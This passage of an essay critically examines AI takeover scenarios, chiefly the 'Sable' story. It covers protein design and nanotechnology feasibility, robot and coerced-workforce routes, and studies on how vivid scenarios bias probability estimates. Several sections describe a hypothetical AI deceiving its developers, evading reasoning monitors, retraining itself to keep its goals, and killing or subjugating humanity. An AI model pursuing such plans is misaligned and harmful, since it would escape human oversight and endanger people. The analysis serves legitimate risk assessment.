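| OpenAI: new binding loops for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 70% |
| OpenAI: redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 66% |
| Anthropic: new proteins for 15 targets | Several sets | 22–35%, depending on the set-up |

The antibody work started from molecules that already bound, which probably explains much of its higher success rate. For new proteins, 凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical of protein design today.

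Even a 10.9% success rate is useful to someone who can test many designs. If each design succeeded or failed independently, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.891²⁰). In practice, some targets are much harder than others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic couldn't confirm binding for any of 90 designs against one notoriously smooth protein. On another target, the less capable Claude model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic wasn't sure why.

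Yudkowsky's story requires something harder, a system of proteins that takes instructions and builds things. The person who combines the proteins doesn't know what they are for, so can't sort the good designs from the bad. If the system had ten new parts and each worked 10.9% of the time, all ten would work about once in four billion attempts. At 35% each, it would be about once in 36,000. For the whole system to have an even chance of working, each part would have to work more than 93% of the time. Testing the parts separately would mostly solve this problem, but then the AI would need a laboratory and more time.

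A superintelligence might reach 93% by calculation alone, but it is hard to tell from computer scores how close anyone is. On a computer-scored benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Yet OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that such evaluations are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI's gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires real laboratory work.

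The evidence therefore only partly supports this step. AI can predict most protein shapes, as Yudkowsky expected, and it can often design a protein that sticks to a chosen target. But the story depends on a machine made of several new proteins working together, and none of these experiments tested one.

### The plan to build with single atoms

Yudkowsky relies on Drexler's exploratory engineering for the physics of his story. Drexler proposed shrinking a factory to the scale of molecules. Tiny arms and conveyor belts would assemble materials piece by piece, and the factory could build a copy of itself. After 30 doublings, one factory would become about a billion. Drexler expected engineered proteins to form the first generation. In Yudkowsky's story, too, proteins build the first crude factory, and later machines are made of something much stronger.

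In 2022 Yudkowsky called those later machines "diamondoid bacteria". The following year titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, tried to find out what they were and how close anyone was to building them. He found no scientific paper that used the phrase, which Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021. But the idea was based on a real research project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. It aimed to build a molecular factory out of diamond and similar materials.

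Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Freitas and Merkle wanted to push molecules into place with a tool, a technique called mechanosynthesis. In one of their studies, a simulated tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, lets them bond to it, and withdraws. A tool that small cannot grip its load by friction, so it has to bond chemically with the carbon and then break that bond at the right moment.

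The carbon bonded easily to the surface in the simulation. But when the tool pulled away, the carbon tended to come with it, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. With germanium atoms holding the carbon, the tool failed in four runs out of five, and with silicon it failed every time. Two tools that met could also fuse, which is a serious problem for a factory that needs enormous numbers of them. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. This result surprised titotal, but he said he didn't know enough about the method to assess it, so it is unclear whether the design would work.

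The laboratory results were worse. The project had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had joined after criticising the idea in detail in 2004. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. One problem was that the microscope's tip loses its fine structure in use. On silicon, researchers can often restore the tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place.

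Moriarty's team gave up on diamond, switched to silicon, and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch there. This was a success, but it didn't involve adding atoms to build anything.

The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have a working prototype, programmable assembly and many tools running in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, it ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on a diamond surface. It also had much less money than it wanted, so difficulty may explain only part of the delay. Yudkowsky had been even more optimistic in 1999, when he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

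When titotal asked Moriarty about Yudkowsky's scenario, he answered, "We are a long, long, loooong way from the scenario Yudkowsky describes." IBM researchers had used a microscope to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used that kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal's own guess was at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all.

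Researchers have had more success with softer materials. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down in response to changes in the solution's acidity. Others fold DNA into boxes and similar shapes, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. One of titotal's readers knew of at least two companies that were still pursuing molecular assembly in 2023. This work is far from a factory that copies itself, but it suggests that the first such factory would look more like biology than diamond machinery.

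Protein folding was a more promising problem than nanotechnology in several ways, though people who expect nanotechnology to arrive can point out that critics were wrong about folding. Cells fold proteins all the time, so it was clearly possible, and AlphaFold 2 had decades of measured structures to learn from. Diamond mechanosynthesis has no natural example and no large archive of experiments. Algae are a closer precedent for the general idea of nanotechnology, because they use sunlight and simple chemicals to make copies of themselves.

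### Whether a superintelligence would need trial and error

*Contra EY* objects that Yudkowsky's plan assumes the AI can get a completely new technology right without much trial and error. An American fighter plane went from design to completion in 143 days in the 1940s, but its designers could learn from decades of earlier aircraft. Progress took much longer when there was little to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to make their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the first laboratory work to mass manufacture. The post concludes that an AI would need 30 years or more, however clever it was, because it would depend on humans to carry out its experiments.

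The historical figures probably overstate the delay. They include years in which people lacked money or customers, or were simply thinking. But even a very fast thinker has to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. If a project needs *k* rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes a time *t*, then the whole project takes

*T* ≥ *k* × *t*

If each round takes three days, two rounds fit in a week, and a project that needs 100 rounds takes 300 days. Most of the disagreement is about how far *k* could fall.

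We should expect many rounds partly because simulation can't yet replace experiment. The exact equations of quantum mechanics are practical to solve only for very small systems, so researchers use approximations, and titotal notes that a high-quality simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. He also thinks the microscope problem in Nottingham was the kind of practical obstacle that theorists easily miss and only a specialist could predict.

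But an AI could be an expert in every field. In 2004, before his team had started working with the diamond, Moriarty wrote that even the most basic reaction in the plan was "practically near-impossible". An AI with his knowledge might have foreseen the problem and chosen another material, though it would still have had to find one that worked.

Several of titotal's readers thought a superintelligence might need very few experiments. One imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. This commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing the technology, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable than this group. The commenter also thought the question mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would already have made humanity obsolete by then.

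Another reader complained that titotal had shown only how hard the work is for people. This reader argued that physics would limit a superintelligence, but what people find difficult today would not. Someone might prove from physics, for example, that the machines would need more energy to form their chemical bonds than they could ever collect.

A third reader calculated that sunlight would take thousands of years to power the conversion of 1% of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide into diamond machines. The calculation is wrong because it starts from 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere contains only about 7 × 10¹⁶. At 390 kilojoules a mole, turning all of it into diamond would take about 3 × 10²² joules, which the Earth receives from the sun in about two days. The energy required therefore doesn't rule the machines out, although other physical limits might.

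It is fair to ask anyone who says that no superintelligence could ever build such machines for a physical limit that rules them out. But an author who offers the plan as proof that an AI could win within a week has to show that the plan would work, and the absence of a known limit doesn't show that. Nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology is impossible, or that an AI could develop it using only a few laboratory orders and an unwitting helper. While that step remains unproven, a plot that relies on it isn't an existence proof.

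### What the story needs nanotechnology for

In reply to his critics, titotal said that he had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole, only to investigate one method. Some answered that the method hardly mattered. One compared the situation to a warning that a resourceful saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boiler. If an engineer explains that the boiler can't explode, the saboteur can do something else, so this reader's estimate of the chance that the ship will sink wouldn't measurably change. Another reader replied that if people had offered ten methods as the clearest examples and all ten had failed, everyone should lower their estimate of the risk, so one failure should lower it a little.

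The second reader is right, but the ship example is simpler than Yudkowsky's story. A hole in the hull can do everything the exploding boiler was supposed to do. In Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology kills everyone, does so before anyone notices, and lets the AI keep its computers running and make new ones after no people are left to do it. A substitute might do only some of these things.

Yudkowsky made a similar point when someone suggested that he talk about pandemics instead, since many people find nanotechnology far-fetched. He answered that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step in my own larger argument". The AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on, and a disease doesn't provide any. He preferred the example of an AI that adapts algae, which are already microscopic solar-powered factories, to build computing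 hardware. He also worried that pandemics would make people imagine a film in which the humans fight back and win.

His reply makes the plan more coherent but harder to defend. Every plan where the AI kills everyone and survives now requires it to manage without people, as all of the RAND study's extinction scenarios did. Adapted algae would avoid the problems with diamond, but nobody has made algae that build computers, so this version needs a new technology too.

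One of titotal's readers described easy nanotechnology as central to the story in which "everyone dies with no warning" and the AI meets no opposition, but thought humanity could still be vulnerable in other ways. Others say nanotechnology isn't essential, and they are also right if they mean the general claim that an AI could defeat humanity.

### Robots, human workers and patience

The most developed alternative uses robots. In an online debate about takeover without nanotechnology, one participant imagined that everyone on Earth had suddenly died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots scavenge chips, panels and parts, so there are soon more copies of the AI and more robots. An opponent replied that the power grid would fail within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks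 at most. But solar panels don't need a grid and can last for 30 years. Once the opponent noticed that the AI had its own panels, the opponent agreed that it could rebuild, although painfully and slowly.

If the number of robots doubled every year, two would become about two million in 20 years, before the first panels wore out. Eventually the robots would run out of parts to salvage and have to make chips. The participant who proposed the example thought the AI could use slow, simple machines in huge numbers, since it wouldn't have to compete on cost.

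The example starts after the most dangerous part of the plan, when no people are left to interfere. It also assumes that a very capable AI can run on one chip, whereas the opponent expected the first dangerous AIs to need much more computing power. If people were still alive, the AI would have to get its robots without alarming anyone. *Contra EY* quotes an engineer saying that no factory runs entirely without people, and that automated production lines need physical changes before they can make anything new. Even an existing chip factory takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The post predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots for its supplies. That guess may be much too high, since people are trying to automate factories anyway, but the work would take much longer than a week and would be hard to hide.

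One commenter tells sceptics another version, in which the AI kills most of humanity but keeps a small workforce that depends on it for medicine. These people maintain the AI's hardware and build the beginnings of its own industry. The commenter had tried the story on fewer than ten people, who seemed to find it less like science fiction than a story about nanotechnology. It resembles the middle of the Sable story. People have often forced others to work by controlling what they needed to live. But these workers would have strong reasons to sabotage the machines, so the AI would have to watch them closely for years.

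An AI could also wait. Companies are building data centres and robots for their own reasons, and an AI that seemed helpful might let them continue until it no longer needed anyone. A sceptic of Yudkowsky's plan argued that this delay would give other AIs time to appear, and that some of them would defend people. The sceptic also thought an AI might do better by cooperating with humans indefinitely, because they are so useful in the physical world. One reply was that a hostile AI would cooperate as readily as a friendly one, while checking at each stage whether it could manage alone yet.

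Without nanotechnology or some biological equivalent, nobody has described a workable way for an AI with little more than an internet connection to kill everyone in the same second, without warning, and then keep operating without them. That version fails as a demonstration, although it might still be possible. A slower version still works as a demonstration. In it, the AI spends years gaining money, helpers and machines, and attacks only once it can do without people or can force enough of them to work. Karnofsky's argument, which never relied on exotic technology, is also unaffected, because his AIs can win by controlling people without killing them. But in the slower versions the AI depends on people for much longer, so they have more time to notice what it is doing and stop it.

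## How stories change readers' estimates of probability

An author who labels a takeover story "not a prediction" is asking readers to do something difficult, which is to picture the events closely enough to see that they could happen without coming to think them much more likely than before. Some increase in a reader's estimate is reasonable. Someone who thought no AI could ever win should reconsider after seeing a route that works, but someone who already assumed one existed has learned much less.

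Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that for some people "the danger feels a lot more real" once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event affects people's estimates of its probability.

### Scenarios that seem likelier than their own endings

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because any year with both events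 is also a year with a suspension. But the average estimate for the combination was more than three times as high.

| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| 245 students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (a Californian earthquake causes it) |

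The averages are geometric means, and different people answered each version. Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension a 30% chance if there is an invasion, the chance of both is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind more easily and raises the forecaster's estimate.

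A takeover story is a long chain of causes, and a good writer makes each event seem to follow naturally from the last. Giving a character a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a secretive businessman under police investigation. Some students judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police." The second group thought their statement more likely, even though the first statement covers a killing for any reason. In the researchers' experience, a motive raises the estimate most when it explains the act, seems fairly likely, and is something the reader wouldn't have thought of.

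The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. The forecasters who read only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, and learning of a plausible cause is a good reason to raise an estimate. No forecaster contradicted themselves, because none saw both versions. A takeover story can also give readers a good reason to raise their estimates, by describing a plausible cause they hadn't considered.

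This doesn't explain why people still rate the more detailed version as more probable when they see both. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. Statistical training helps somewhat. On a version with rating scales, only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. But practising doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made it 91% of the time.

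The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many women out of 100 like Linda are bank tellers. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the blogger Jason Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made fewer errors when they could think about numbers of individuals. It is hard to think about a takeover this way, because it would happen at most once.

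The conjunction fallacy is roughly the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, so the same plot can seem too likely to someone who reads it as a story and too unlikely to someone who multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can "establish the feasibility of outcomes", but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, which they call potentially "highly misleading". People who write takeover stories say something similar about their own work, but it is unclear whether readers can accept a story as evidence that an outcome is possible without also using it to judge how likely that outcome is.

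### Imagining without explaining

People often judge an event likely when they can easily imagine it or recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this habit before the 1976 American presidential election by asking 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did.

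In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. So the effect doesn't extend to every related judgement.

Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined event came about, and their estimates did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. If takeover stories work the same way, a story with a sound mechanism and one with a gap in its mechanism might raise a reader's estimate by the same amount, and the size of the increase would be a poor guide to how good the argument was.

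Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think it more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had only received information about it. In a 1985 follow-up, Gregory and two other colleagues asked people to imagine being in a car accident. In a later telephone survey that seemed unrelated, these people agreed more with statements favouring traffic safety than people who had imagined something irrelevant. So imagining a danger may also change what people want done about it, an effect that people who write takeover stories often hope for.

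### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Some consultants use scenarios to reduce overconfidence, by making clients imagine futures they would normally ignore. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tried this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through detailed scenarios about the Japanese economy and the break-up of Canada.

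The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, an expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when only one outcome can happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen.

Tetlock's explanation is that people find it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind while they follow one in detail. When experts imagine Canada breaking up, for example, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, Alberta considers joining the United States, and each development seems plausible when the experts get to it.

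If an expert's estimates for every possible outcome add up to 158%, the expert can correct them by dividing each one by 1.58, which turns 40% into about 25%. Someone who reads only takeover stories has no such total to check. When the stories raise that reader's estimate of a takeover, the added probability is taken from futures that nobody has described to them.

The experts who made the largest errors were "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned. Foxes, in Tetlock's terms, draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, tended to dismiss the odd scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Dismissing every strange scenario is also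 a mistake, since one of them may come true. But these findings suggest that knowing a lot about AI and being open-minded might not protect a reader from giving a vivid story too much weight.

### What the story leaves out

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment on whether people notice when a list of possible failures is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again, with its main numbers.

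Students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures each branch caused. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The 93 students who saw it assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". Other students saw a version without three of the six branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

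| Who answered | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues conclude that they did almost as badly as the students. The figures suggest they did a little better than that. When the same branches were missing, the students moved about 16% of those branches' share into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41% (the 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram had given "all other problems" 6%). But the groups were small, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

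In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations for why people underrate the missing branches. The most general was availability, meaning that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to made people underrate the missing branches even more.

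A single takeover story resembles a diagram with one branch. A reader who finds a fatal flaw in it may feel that most of the danger has gone, because they never saw the other routes. In the earlier model with three routes and a shared step, showing that a step used by only one route can't work should lower the chance that some route works from 0.525 to 0.45. A reader who had heard of only that route might lower it to almost zero.

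The same reader can make both mistakes. Suppose a careful estimate would give a Sable-like takeover a 1% chance and all other kinds of takeover 9%, for a total of 10%. After reading the book, someone might give the Sable-like kind 4% and the others 3%, for a total of 7%. That reader would overestimate the route in the story fourfold but underestimate the total. So even if vivid stories make readers overestimate the routes they describe, those readers don't necessarily worry too much about takeover.

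### Studies of AI risk, and whether a label helps

There seems to be no published experiment on whether a label such as "not a prediction" changes what readers conclude from a takeover story. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of bias, and it isn't encouraging. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked people how often various things kill Americans. People overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. People couldn't avoid the sources of these biases even when the researchers specifically told them to, and that warning was more explicit than "not a prediction". But their picture of homicide came from years of real news, and a single story that readers know is invented may be easier to discount.

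Slovic and colleagues also give a historical example. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that a newly created organism might escape, and soon regretted it. Slovic and colleagues quote an observer who reported that the scariest scenarios got the most publicity and that many discussions "completely lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical". This is one person's account of one debate, but it describes what writers of takeover stories are trying to prevent.

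Research on how people respond to AI risk is recent, and there is little of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. The median probability they gave for an existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject beforehand. The study interprets the results as belief updating, partly because people whose probabilities rose more also tended to become more confident. But a vivid impression could raise both as easily as a good argument could. The audience had also chosen to attend, and they heard a talk rather than a story, so the result can't show what a story would do by itself.

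*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid near-future scenario. Two were well-known warnings, one by Stuart Russell and one by Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing what to read. But the passages differ in author and argument as well as vividness, so a difference between the groups wouldn't show that the storytelling caused it.

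The largest recent experiments concern other policy risks. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future where some policy risk has come true. They ran one experiment on science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on satellite cybersecurity, with 894. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's short account of it did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than writing about something unrelated did, by 0.80 and 0.90. This worked even for people with a low opinion of AI. But a takeover story could make the danger feel closer to a reader without changing how probable the reader thinks it is.

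The label's effect would not be difficult to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the Sable story with a "not a prediction" label, the same story without it, the abstract argument in plain prose, or an unrelated text, then ask them separately whether an AI could take over and how likely it is that one will. If the label works, both groups who read the story should become more willing to say that an AI could take over, but those who saw the label should raise their probability estimates less. If estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a difference of five points 80% of the time would take about 565 people per group at the usual 5% significance threshold. The four groups would total about 2,260 people, not many more than Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited for their two experiments.

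### What authors can do

Until somebody runs that experiment, it seems unwise to rely on a disclaimer alone. The fault-tree research gives authors a good reason to tell several stories, because each one shows readers a branch they would otherwise overlook. But when Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch of the diagram into two, people thought that kind of failure more important, although nothing else had changed. Two stories in which the AI hides in the same way at different companies also split one branch into two, so stories that share few steps would be more informative.

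Tetlock's result suggests adding stories that end well and asking readers to estimate the probabilities of all the endings together, so that they can see whether the total is more than 100%. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught some participants to generate scenarios while watching for totals above 100%, and warned them against overpredicting change.

Authors can also separate the details that matter from those that are only scenery. *Burdensome Details*, an essay by Yudkowsky himself, mocks a forecaster who announces that China will start an arms race, and asks, "Where did that specific detail come from?" In the Sable story, the company's name and the overnight mathematics problems are scenery, but the pandemic serves a purpose in the plan. Stating each step's purpose in advance makes later repairs fairer and lets a reader who rejects the pandemic see what is left.

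It is harder to decide whether to give a probability. If an author gives none, readers will supply their own, probably just after vividly imagining a takeover. An author who gives probabilities should give two, for instance one in a million for the plot as written and 10% for a takeover by any route. Leaving readers to work out how the two are related would be risky. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded Linda's first option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still rated the narrower description as more probable. The drawback of giving probabilities is that the author's 10% may be little more than a gut feeling, and readers may adopt it because it is the only estimate of the overall risk on the page.

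An author who claims only that a catastrophe is possible can reasonably decline to give a probability, but it would help to ask readers to write down their own estimate before they start. If their estimate has risen by the end, they can try to name the step that changed their mind. A reader who hadn't known that an AI could rent servers without meeting anyone, for example, has learned something. Readers who can't name a step may have been swayed only by the story's vividness.

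### A more believable Sable

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video on its channel AI in Context. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the video changed and why. The video leaves out some details for simplicity, such as the several waves of the pandemic. It changes others to make Sable more like a scaled-up version of existing language models, and those changes also affect how the plan could work.

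| | In the book | In the video | What the change could make harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Sable reasons | In long strings of numbers | In tokens, the pieces of text that current models use | Hiding its plans from people who read its reasoning |
| How it runs | As one mind spread over 200,000 chips | As many separate copies | Acting together without giving the plan away |
| How it preserves its goals | By choosing thoughts that its next round of training will reinforce | By retraining itself | Getting access to its own model file and concealing the change |

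The video's makers say they want to show that a dangerous scenario may not need a major breakthrough in how AI works, and that they don't mean to criticise the book's realism. If the plan in the video works, it supports a broader existence claim than the book's plan does, because it covers AIs that lack the special abilities of the book's AI, Sable. But without those abilities, it is also harder to show that the plan works. For example, an AI that reasons in text can't get past Galvanic's monitoring the way Sable does, and needs another way.

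Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that developers will build an AI with all of the book's special features, and a 40% chance that the book's plan would work for such an AI. The book's route then has a 12% chance of being possible. If the reader is sure that developers will build the more ordinary AI in the video, the video's route is more likely than the book's as long as its plan would work more than 12% of the time. A viewer who finds the video more believable has probably noticed that its AI is more familiar, but may not have noticed that the plan has lost some of its advantages.

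A change can also make a story more believable without changing the plan. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. The video leaves this out, partly to keep its Sable closer to current systems. Some viewers may find the story easier to believe as a result, but the plan never used the proof, so it is no more or less likely to work.

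A page that accompanies the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" They include research on models that resist being shut down, recognise when they are being tested, or pretend to share their developers' aims. The page also links to critics of the book, including the Mechanize essay. The sources help viewers more than a disclaimer would, because viewers can check individual steps of the story against real events. Those precedents make it more credible that an AI might try what Sable does, but they don't show that it could complete every step in sequence while people who had read the same research were trying to stop it.
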